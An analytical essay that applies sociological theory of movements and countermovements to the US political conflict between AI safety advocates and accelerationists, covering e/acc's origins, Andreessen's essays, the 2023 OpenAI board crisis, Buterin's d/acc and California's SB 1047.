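# AI safety and its accelerationist opposition as movement and countermovement

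## What is a countermovement, and who are the two sides?

A countermovement is organised opposition that makes contrary claims on the same issue as an existing social movement and adapts to that movement as the two contend. According to *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of the research, sociologists took up the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, when opposition to the reform movements of the previous years was growing. Their best-known case is the American conflict over abortion. Since 2023 the United States has had a conflict over artificial intelligence that looks similar. One side wants rules or restraint on AI because it thinks advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. The other wants companies to build AI fast, under light regulation. The two sides have fought over state bills, federal orders and, in the November 2026 midterms, seats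 in Congress. The concept of a countermovement may explain this conflict, or it may only relabel an industry defending itself. The answer depends largely on when each side organised and what it was responding to.

### The two sides

AI safety advocates seek rules or restraint because advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. They include academic researchers, some employees of AI companies, nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, and some wealthy donors. Many have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good. Safety advocates disagree about remedies. Some would be satisfied with requiring developers to test their models and report the results to the government, while the protest group PauseAI wants to halt work on the most powerful systems. Few advocates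 oppose technology in general, and many build AI for a living.

Accelerationists favour fast AI development and light regulation. Some call themselves accelerationists, notably the followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online current that began in 2022, while others are given the name by their critics. The wider camp includes venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, as well as company executives, trade associations and politicians who fear that regulation would give China the lead. They share a policy preference more than a set of beliefs. A trade association's lobbyist and an anonymous e/acc poster may oppose the same bill for different reasons.

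AI populists are a separate force. They attack the industry's wealth and power, its data centres and its effects on jobs, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. They are sometimes on the same side of a vote as safety advocates, but a win for them is not necessarily a win for AI safety.

Some American legal terms come up often in this conflict. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The spending it reports for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do political work and generally doesn't have to name its donors. Preemption occurs when a federal law or action overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

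### What AI safety had gained by the end of 2023

Within eight months of 2023 the safety advocates went from the margins of policy to the centre of it:

- On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. No major laboratory paused.
- On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
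- On 21 July the White House announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments, among them outside testing of models before release.
- On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Developers of the very largest models now had to tell the federal government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests.
- On 1 and 2 November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm.
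- In the same two days the United States and Britain announced the first government AI safety institutes, bodies whose staff would test advanced models.

These gains are of different kinds. The open letters changed no rules, but they drew press attention and put extinction on the public agenda, which sociologists count as signs of a movement's success. The executive order had legal force, but it also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, subjects on which other groups had pressed the administration for years, so the safety advocates can claim only part of the credit for it. Three of the companies with the most at stake had also lent their names to the May statement, which a threatened industry would not usually do.

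### What counts as a countermovement

Early writers disagreed about what countermovements oppose. In 1980, Mottl defined a countermovement as a conscious, collective and organised effort to halt or reverse social change. Lo objected in 1982 that this definition was too broad, since it would include environmentalists who fight air pollution. Lo also argued that countermovements often press for changes of their own, and defined a countermovement instead as a movement that mobilises against another movement.

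The choice of definition affects which side of the AI dispute counts as the countermovement. On Mottl's definition it would be the safety advocates, because they are trying to slow a change already under way. Lo's definition leaves the direction of change open. So does the one that the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg adopted in their 1996 article *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*, the starting point for most later work. They define a countermovement as a movement that makes claims contrary to those of an original movement. On either of these definitions the accelerationists can qualify, even though they want more change, sooner.

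Zald (1979), in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, thought that a countermovement need not be conservative, since either side of such a conflict may look backward or forward and may be on the left or the right. Lo allowed for left-wing countermovements, but elsewhere he treated countermovements as a kind of conservative movement and pointed out that most American ones had been right-wing. Mottl supposed that movements challenge groups of higher social rank, while countermovements respond to challenges from below. Vidomus reports that most later authors agree at least that countermovements tend to have better connections to elites. The accelerationists, with their investors and executives, fit that pattern. But AI safety has also had rich donors and governments willing to listen, and social rank does not separate the two camps as clearly as it separated employers from a labour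 union.

Scholars disagree about whether a countermovement must be reactive. Zald and Useem, in 1987, gave weight to the order of events, with the countermovement mobilising second, though perhaps after a long delay. They called the relation "a sometimes loosely coupled tango of mobilization and demobilization". Peleg, who in 2000 compared the Israeli settler movement Gush Emunim with its opponent Peace Now, rejected the distinction between movement and countermovement, arguing that either side may demand change at one moment and react to the other at the next. Werum and Winders found the roles similarly blurred in American disputes over gay rights between 1974 and 1999. Supporters of those rights had moved towards the centre of power, while opponents had moved away from it and come to rely more on popular initiatives such as local referendums. As a compromise, Meyer and Staggenborg use "movement"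 and "countermovement" for the early stages of a conflict and "opposing movements" once it has gone on for some time. The AI conflict is only a few years old, so it may still be possible to say which side came first.

A countermovement must also be a movement, and whether the accelerationists are one is open to doubt. Simin Fadaee, in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), excludes scattered protests and crowds because they have too little organisation, and interest groups because they are more tightly organised and harder to join or leave. Zald was less strict. He called the supporters of nuclear power a movement, even though they looked more like a pressure group, with enormous technical expertise and one or two peak associations. Their opponents had a mass following and had marched on Washington.

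### Why countermovements arise

Meyer and Staggenborg argue that a countermovement is likely to arise if the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some group, and allies are available to help the opposition organise. All three conditions belong to an approach to protest that emphasises political opportunity. This term refers to the features of a political system at a given time that make collective action easier or harder, such as allies in office or divided authority.

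Success matters because a failing movement gives nobody a reason to organise against it. Once a movement has put an issue on the public agenda, won press coverage or influenced a law, people who dislike its aims have something to fear. Zald and Useem added that a successful movement has a "demonstration effect", because its opponents learn from it that collective action works. They also held that a crushing victory produces no countermovement, because the losers see no hope of undoing it, although such victories are rare. Meyer and Staggenborg give the related example of American restrictions on smoking in public. Many smokers supported the restrictions, and when the tobacco industry tried to raise a citizens' movement against them, the opposition stayed weak and scattered. The gains most likely to provoke a countermovement are therefore large enough to alarm people but insecure enough to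 reverse. Biden's executive order was such a gain, since any later president could revoke it.

Zald warned against reading the sequence too literally. Opposition can exist in what he called latent form, as preferences that nobody has yet organised. Opposition to abortion, for example, existed and was even built into institutions well before anyone mobilised it in a movement. Technology investors likewise disliked regulation long before AI safety existed. The question is when that dislike led to organisations, funding and campaigns focused on AI.

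Research on climate politics raises a more serious difficulty. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of organisations that opposed climate action between 1990 and 2018, argues that such groups form mainly in reaction to what states do. A government policy makes far more people aware of an issue than scattered activists can. It also raises costs for particular interests and gives opponents one clear target. If the same holds for AI, the accelerationists may have organised against the Biden administration and the legislatures, and the safety advocates may have mattered only insofar as they had influenced those governments. The accelerationists would still be a countermovement of sorts, but one less closely connected to the movement it is supposed to counter.

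People organize against a movement because they feel threatened by it, and how widely the threat is felt matters as much as how severe it is. A campaign that touches on family, prosperity or freedom upsets more people than a campaign to protect one stretch of forest. Meyer and Staggenborg add that opposition is likely to become a lasting countermovement only if its leaders can present the dispute as part of "larger value cleavages in society" (quoted in Fadaee). A company that objects to the cost of filing safety reports, for example, could begin to turn its grievance into a cause by persuading outsiders that the reports endanger free inquiry or national strength. Sociologists call this framing. A frame is an account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what to do about it, and opponents build a counterframe to discredit it.

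Movements sometimes increase the threat they pose by their own choices. Vidomus cites a 2009 study by Crowley of the movement against domestic violence, which for a long time had hardly any organised opponents. Its campaigners later broadened their description of potential abusers to include all men in divorce proceedings, and fathers' rights groups mobilised to demand that it be narrowed again. On this account, opposition can depend heavily on how many people a movement's proposals seem to accuse or burden.

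Allies give a countermovement the means to act. People with money or office who feel threatened may support one in the hope of turning events round, and Lo noted that a government can steer resources to a movement, lend it legitimacy or even provide its leaders. Threatened elites can instead hire lobbyists or form an ordinary pressure group, and Meyer and Staggenborg accept that opposition often takes that form. Zald and Useem thought that because companies answer to shareholders and governments to voters, their backing pushes a countermovement towards milder tactics unless they can keep a public distance from it. Industry lobbies commonly get round this by setting up front groups, which can act more freely than the firms behind them.

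### What keeps the conflict going

Meyer and Staggenborg argue that once both sides have organised, the conflict lasts when the state encourages challengers without satisfying them. A hearing, a sympathetic agency or a bill passed only in part gives a movement reason to carry on and its opponents something to reverse.

Divided authority makes such partial results common. Meyer and Staggenborg therefore expected opposing movements to arise and persist more easily in federal countries such as the United States, Canada and Germany, where levels of government can compete, than in unitary ones such as France or Italy. Peleg disagreed, because Israel has a unitary government and still produced two long-running opposing movements. He attributed them to the society's deep division over values. The United States has both divided authority and a divided society, so an American case such as AI can hardly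 settle the disagreement.

A venue is an election or any level or branch of government that decides policy. Venue shifting means moving a dispute to a venue where one's own side expects to do better. Zald compared opposing movements to nations at war, one stronger at sea and the other on land, and observed that a victory on one battlefield moves the fighting to the next. For example, when supporters of legal abortion won in the Supreme Court, their opponents turned to fighting the use of federal funds. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because movements are loose collections of groups, some of them use only persuasion, and the state can arbitrate between them as nobody does between great powers.

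Scholars disagree about whether a side that moves to a new venue gives up the old one. Meyer and Staggenborg thought organisers leave an arena once it wholly favours their side, for instance because allies in office have adopted their agenda and carry on the work. Peleg replied that neither side can risk leaving any arena. Vidomus finds the criticism a little unfair, because the two movements Peleg studied were evenly matched and neither had allies in government who could take over its work.

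Meyer and Staggenborg also expected critical events, such as a major court ruling, to restart mobilisation on both sides by changing what each hopes for or fears. In *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics*, Meyer and Staggenborg (2008) used historical accounts and events reported in the New York Times between 1959 and 1996. They found that each side's strategy responded both to political opportunities and to what the other side did. The side with the advantage tended to decide where the conflict took place and in what terms. During long stalemates without critical events, the two sides made their demands more or less independently of each other, so a quiet year may show very little interaction.

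Meyer and Staggenborg describe a movement and its countermovement as more tightly coupled the more one side's agenda, tactics and choice of venue depend on the other's. They expect the two sides' tactics to converge when one side dominates and one venue matters more than the rest, partly because organisations must adapt to each venue's rules.

In 1993, Jasper and Poulsen showed how this can work against a movement that wins early. They compared three campaigns against animal experiments in which the protesters had similar resources and tactics. At first the protesters stopped the experiments altogether. Later campaigns had less success, and some of the targeted institutions kept their experiments intact. The state had hardly intervened. Jasper and Poulsen concluded that the later campaigns struggled because the research institutions had organised in the meantime. The institutions pooled information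 and money, helped one another cover up weak points, and learned to avoid blunders such as arrogant replies to critics.

Opposition can also help a movement. Activists who had begun to drift away may return when they see what they could lose, although Fetner (2001) found that only the issues under attack at the time benefited. Zald mentioned the opposite possibility, that strong mobilisation on one side leaves the other in despair.

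### Predictions for the AI case

A theory with this many parts can explain almost anything after the fact. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) repeats a warning that the concept of political opportunity could become a "sponge" that soaks up every feature of a movement's surroundings. So each expectation about AI needs a possible finding that would count against it.

1. Organised opposition grows after AI safety's visible gains, and its founders and donors point to those gains as their reason. The prediction fails if the groups, money and lobbyists were already in place, or if they grew in step with something else, such as company revenues.
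2. The people and firms that join are those whom safety proposals threaten, and they present the dispute as one about large values. Heavy funding from people with little to lose would count against this, as would a campaign that never got beyond technical objections.
3. The opposition expands when officials or rich backers become available to it. If it grew just as fast without them, or failed to grow once they appeared, allies were not the missing ingredient.
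4. The conflict continues while government gives each side part of what it wants. A side that gave up after a partial defeat would be evidence against this, and so would full-scale conflict after a decisive settlement.
5. Critical events, such as the passage or veto of a major bill, set off new activity in both camps. Steady growth that ignores such events would tell against it. So would a response from one camp only.
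6. The side that loses in one venue moves to another, and its opponent follows. Here the contrary evidence would be that each side stayed where it was strongest, or moved for reasons unrelated to a loss.
7. Each side takes up tactics and kinds of organisation that the other has used against it. If both copied them from older industries or campaigns, with no regard to each other, the resemblance proves nothing.

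Some of these patterns would appear even if the opposition were only business lobbying. The firms with the most to lose would pay for it and seek out friendly officials and venues. The timing of the first organisations and the response to critical events are better tests of whether it is a countermovement, provided they show people organising against the safety advocates and not just against a bill that would have cost them money. Imitation of the safety advocates is even better evidence, because a trade association has little reason to model itself on its critics.

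None of this requires the two sides to be equally strong, though theorists have tended to assume that they roughly are. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), which followed 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States from 1945 to 2015, found marked asymmetries. The AI conflict could easily be lopsided too, with investors and companies on one side and mostly nonprofits on the other. A stronger side has less need to respond to every move its opponent makes.

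## Did effective accelerationism begin as a reaction to AI safety?

Effective accelerationism began partly as a reaction to AI safety, but not to anything safety advocates had won from governments. Its founders introduced the name at the end of May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost ten months before the open letter calling for a pause. They knew AI safety as a subculture, and they disliked it enough to name effective accelerationism after effective altruism, whose donors funded much of the work on AI safety. They also had other grievances, mostly against the big technology companies that employed several of the founders. The investors who took up the cause in 2023 fit the countermovement theory better than the founders do.

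### The first posts

The earliest posts survive in Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture. On 31 May 2022 a Twitter user joked about having invented a philosophy "with the boys", and a user called swarthy replied with its name. The British philosopher Nick Land had already developed accelerationism as a theory of capitalism, and Twitter had left-wing, right-wing and "unconditional" versions. On 1 June a user called Beff Jezos defined the new one as "what you get when ML engineers have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who wanted to be AI's gatekeepers. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on machine learning (ML) at a large technology company. Forbes revealed his identity, against his will, in December 2023.

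Swarthy also published a short manifesto on 31 May. Its stated goal was to preserve "the light of consciousness", and swarthy conceded in it that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life. Safety advocates would agree with both points. Swarthy differed from them in arguing that nobody could stop the combined force of technology and markets, and that trying to stall it carried risks too. To make the point, swarthy quoted another founder, bayeslord, who had written the day before, "You cannot melt the GPUs" (the chips on which developers train AI). The remark was apparently aimed at Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, who had used melting the world's GPUs as an example of the kind of drastic act that might prevent a catastrophe.

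The founders had AI safety in mind from the first day, but Nadia Asparouhova (2024), in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, found a different grievance behind the first conversations. During the pandemic, a handful of pseudonymous users talked late into the night on Twitter's live audio service. Many worked for big technology companies and thought their employers were timid. Verdon quit his job after three years, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and borrowed money to start a company. He later recalled that talented engineers had felt crushed by bureaucracy and taught to hate themselves, and that he had wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". On this account, e/acc was a reaction to the public's turn against the technology industry after 2016. Asparouhova counts AI safety and effective altruism among e/acc's chief adversaries, but doubts that opposition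 to them explains its appeal to technologists who had nothing to do with AI.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Six weeks later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. They took it to mean that futures are more likely if matter in them captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Life does this well, they argued, and does more of it by copying itself. Intelligence helps living things find resources. They saw companies and states as larger organisms that also compete for resources, and they called capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it moves resources towards whatever civilisation can use.

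Their case for competition rests on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies. If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of a population and grows at a fixed rate *rᵢ*, and the average rate is *r̄*, then its share changes at the rate *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*). The average changes at the rate Σ *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)², which is the variance of the growth rates. For example, if half an economy grows at 2 per cent a year and half at 6, the average starts at 4 per cent and at first rises by 0.04 percentage points a year, whereas it would stay at 4 per cent if everything grew at that rate.

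From this the two founders concluded that central control does harm. In their view, regulators work from simple models and incomplete information, and a corrupt or mistaken authority passes its errors down to everyone. Even total surveillance would not help, because society is too complex for any model that humans can understand. Regulators also make society easier to manage by suppressing the variety it needs to adapt. The founders preferred to let the market find uses for new technology.

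They applied the same reasoning to minds. E/acc had "no particular allegiance" to biology, and some members, including Verdon, expected consciousness to spread to the stars in machines. In their view, there was no need to fear an advanced intelligence without consciousness, because conscious rivals would outcompete it. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought this trust in markets to align AI was the main difference between the two camps.

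The argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe favours to what people should want. One reader replied under the founders' text with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her decay will nourish younger living things. Fisher's theorem doesn't show what people should want either, since it applies to whatever multiplies, good or bad. If machines turned out fitter than humans, competition would favour the machines, which is close to what safety advocates fear. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects on liberal grounds that technology should serve human ends and that people must be free to choose its direction democratically.

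### Which parts needed an opponent?

Most of this doctrine could exist without AI safety. A supporter writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* recognised in the doctrine the subjects of the extropian mailing lists, where technological optimists of the 1990s discussed mind uploading, nanotechnology and settling space. AI safety partly shares this origin. Yudkowsky posted on the same lists, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* later brought AI risk to a wide audience.

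Other parts, including the name, make sense only as replies. Jezos and bayeslord also contrasted their view with that of "anti-AGI factions of EA", meaning effective altruists who opposed artificial general intelligence, and ended with a list of counterarguments to "AGI alarmists". Their case against central control was only partly a reply. Friedrich Hayek had made a similar argument against economic planning decades before, but the founders had reason to apply it to AI because some people wanted AI controlled. They did not object to safety research as such. Bayeslord called work on aligning AI with human welfare valuable "reliability engineering", but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

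A defender of the countermovement theory can answer the problem of dates by pointing out that AI safety had already succeeded by May 2022 in money and standing, though not in law. That February, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched a fund that planned to give away at least $100 million that year, with AI safety among its priorities. In April he led a $580 million investment in Anthropic, a company founded by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety.

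The evidence supports only half of this reply. The founders plainly resented the standing of effective altruism among their peers. But their early texts complain about control and hardly mention money, and the "gatekeepers" in them may not have been safety advocates. About a week before the first posts, Google had announced an image generator called Imagen and declined to release it, citing misuse and social bias, not extinction risk. According to Asparouhova, most of the industry had until then supported AI safety as a financier supports the arts, without engaging with it seriously. A movement in that position threatened few people. The claim that success provokes opposition is almost impossible to disprove if any reputation counts as success.

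### Andreessen's two essays

E/acc remained a small online scene until 2023, when people with money and connections began to adopt it. Its sympathisers included Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Jim O'Neill, an investor and former federal official. Some new supporters added "e/acc" to their online names.

The most influential was Marc Andreessen. On 6 June 2023, a week after the statement on extinction, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argued that AI would extend human intelligence and so improve almost everything, and that the fear of it was a moral panic like those over earlier inventions. He said AI would not decide to kill anyone, because it is mathematics and code, with no evolved drives. He also dismissed fears of mass unemployment and worsening inequality. He accepted that criminals would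 misuse AI, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with them. He saw the greatest danger as China dominating AI globally.

Andreessen sorted the advocates of regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the believers who wanted alcohol banned and the smugglers who profited from the ban. The Baptists sincerely feared AI, while the Bootleggers wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. He counted salaried safety researchers as Bootleggers because they were "paid to be doomers". He called AI risk a cult whose wealthy donors had until recently included Bankman-Fried. He was just as hostile to people who wanted to stop AI from producing hate speech or misinformation, and compared them to the "thought police".

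He gave his reasons a few weeks later to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. He said an "anti-AI movement" was under way, its "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and the demands for regulation had grown until he felt he "couldn't just let that continue". This account supports the countermovement theory, but it is not conclusive. Andreessen also spoke of the industry's duty to explain itself, and Thompson raised the suspicion that investors promote whatever they own, a motive an investor is unlikely to give for writing such an essay. Venture funding had slumped since 2022 while ChatGPT had made AI the industry's great hope, so investors had more to protect than a year earlier, regardless of what safety advocates did.

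Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, widened the attack on 16 October, two weeks before President Biden signed his executive order. He now wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. He described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology under many names, listing "existential risk" first, followed by sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics and others. He also named bureaucracy, central planning, monopolies, academic experts and the precautionary principle, which he blamed for holding back nuclear power. He claimed that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that his case for AI's benefits would have been powerful if he had stopped before listing his enemies.

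The quarrel is sixty years old, so it cannot have begun with AI safety. Andreessen's hostility to regulation looks like Zald's latent opposition, and the events of 2023 gave him an occasion to express it. E/acc gave him some of the language. He listed @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, declared a belief in accelerationism and, like them, described the market as a form of intelligence. He left out their indifference to whether the future is human and said instead that machines "work for us", which is easier for a politician or a business to endorse.

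Effective accelerationism also provoked the AI safety side. In March 2023 the musician Grimes, who moved in the same circles, told e/acc's founders that they were frightening people at nonprofits into agitating for regulation.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, dates e/acc's entry into the mainstream to this episode. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained described the dispute as broadly a fight between effective altruists and effective accelerationists.

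This had some basis in fact. Two of the four directors who voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution, and Altman had tried to have her removed. A third, Ilya Sutskever, led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI.

But Altman was an odd champion for the accelerationists. He had signed the statement on extinction and asked Congress to license powerful models. Sutskever changed his mind within days and signed the staff's letter. The employees also had a financial motive, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for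 OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, some of it about safety procedures, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The dispute is better understood as one over honesty and control, at a company whose board existed partly to put safety ahead of profit.

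The factional reading still had consequences. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism for endangering AI's benefits. Investors who had regarded safety advocates as a nuisance could now believe that they might suddenly wreck a company.

### Buterin's middle position

Six days after Altman's return, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a 10,000-word essay called "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) presented it as a response to Andreessen, and Unchained as a response to the fight at OpenAI.

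*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the main passages of Buterin's essay. Buterin agreed with the accelerationists that technology's benefits are enormous and that even a decade's delay does great harm. He agreed with the safety advocates that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and might cause their extinction. Verdon, by contrast, put the probability of such a catastrophe at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

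Buterin's alternative was "d/acc", in which the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted people to speed up technologies that protect against attack, which he did not expect the pursuit of profit to select. He used Switzerland as an example of how being easy to defend can help a free government last. He distrusted plans that give a small group great power and trust the group to use it well. That objection applies as much to a global AI regulator as to a dominant laboratory. He feared that AI surveillance could let a few hundred people control a whole country, and that robot armies would let dictators rule without anyone's cooperation.

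He also had a practical reason to prefer building defences to forbidding dangers. He had once proposed letting donors in an Ethereum public goods funding scheme pay to reduce the money a harmful project received. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to support.

Nielsen, a scientist who admired the essay, noted that Buterin never specified how to change markets so that they pay for defence, which they tend to undersupply. The harder objection, from safety advocates, is that societies have usually built their defences after a technology has done some damage, as they did with smog and acid rain, and they might not get that chance with a superhuman AI.

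## How did California's SB 1047 organise the opposition?

California's Senate Bill 1047 brought the opponents of AI safety together in one political campaign. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024, less than three months after the crisis at OpenAI. Established trade associations opposed it from the start. Investors, start-up founders and followers of e/acc joined them that spring, as it advanced through the Senate. Several of these newcomers stayed in politics after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

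SB 1047 is a better test of the countermovement theory than Biden's executive order, because safety advocates were directly involved in it. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose or promote it, and SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the group that had published the statement on extinction. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that campaigns against harms from AI. Economic Security California Action worried more about the market power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

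### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. No model on the market had used that much computing power. The bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered one, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

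The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

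Before training a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety plan with any trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. The state Attorney General could sue over violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for the cheapest covered model. The bill would also protect employees who reported dangers.

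### Trade associations first, founders later

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, listed 41 supporters and nine opponents. The supporters were mostly safety groups and small AI companies, along with a few outsiders such as an ironworkers' union. All nine opponents were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Most of them cited an earlier gain for the AI safety movement, Biden's executive order, arguing that it already required developers to share safety tests and that a separate state law would only add confusion.

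Founders and investors mobilised later. From the New World, a newsletter whose writer organised against the bill and held meet-ups in Washington, warned about it that spring. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that by early June partners at Andreessen Horowitz had spoken out against the bill and developers aligned with e/acc were trying to organise their peers. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, said that he and others had first talked privately with Wiener's office and went public when the changes did not satisfy them.

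Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, and he said that the start-up investor Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had asked for comments. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, nevertheless said in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* that the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors. Start-ups made little public protest about the outline but organised once the bill was close to passing one chamber, as the theory would predict.

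On 20 June Y Combinator sent lawmakers a letter signed by more than 140 founders. Geek News Central's *Little Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) called it the firm's "opening salvo". Meta and Google also wrote, as did the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many start-ups. By 1 July Wiener had made concessions to them, adding the $100 million minimum and clarifying that a developer's duty to shut down a model ended once the model left its possession.

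### The August campaign

In August the dispute spread to academics and members of Congress. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, opposed it because she feared it would harm open-source software and academic research. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener opposing the bill, and she and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, whose seat Wiener would seek in 2026, also opposed it.

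OpenAI then opposed the bill too, arguing that rules for the most advanced models should be federal. The pro-bill post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* asked whether OpenAI would support an identical federal bill. The question was fair because Congress was not close to passing one, though many companies do prefer one national rule to fifty state ones.

In *Lies and deception*, a newsletter piece hostile to Andreessen Horowitz, Lovely pointed out that these opponents relied on one another. Pelosi cited Li and the House Democrats, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House Democrats, so the number of opponents grew faster than the number of arguments.

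On 15 August Wiener accepted a large set of amendments, several of them at the request of Anthropic. The bill had by then changed a good deal since the April hearing:

| Provision | April 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million |
| Developer's safety statement | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
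| State body | Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community |
| Official safety guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, also supported it.

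The concessions won over hardly any of the organised opponents. A business coalition wrote in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated 23 August, that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

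### How strong were the objections?

The objection about open models was the strongest. Meta and some other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run and modify the models. Many start-ups build on them because they cannot afford to train their own. Under the final text, someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model became responsible for the result. For less expensive changes, the original developer had to consider in advance what others might do with the model, even though it could not take back the weights after publishing them.

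Wiener replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. It also excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, a founder of Creative Commons, thought the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular with developers. Still, Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill favoured closed models, because a company that published its weights would have taken on more legal risk than one that kept control and sold access. Whether that was justified depends on how dangerous the most powerful open models will be, and the two sides disagreed about that from the start.

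The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicting that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead in open models in 2025, even though the bill had not become law.

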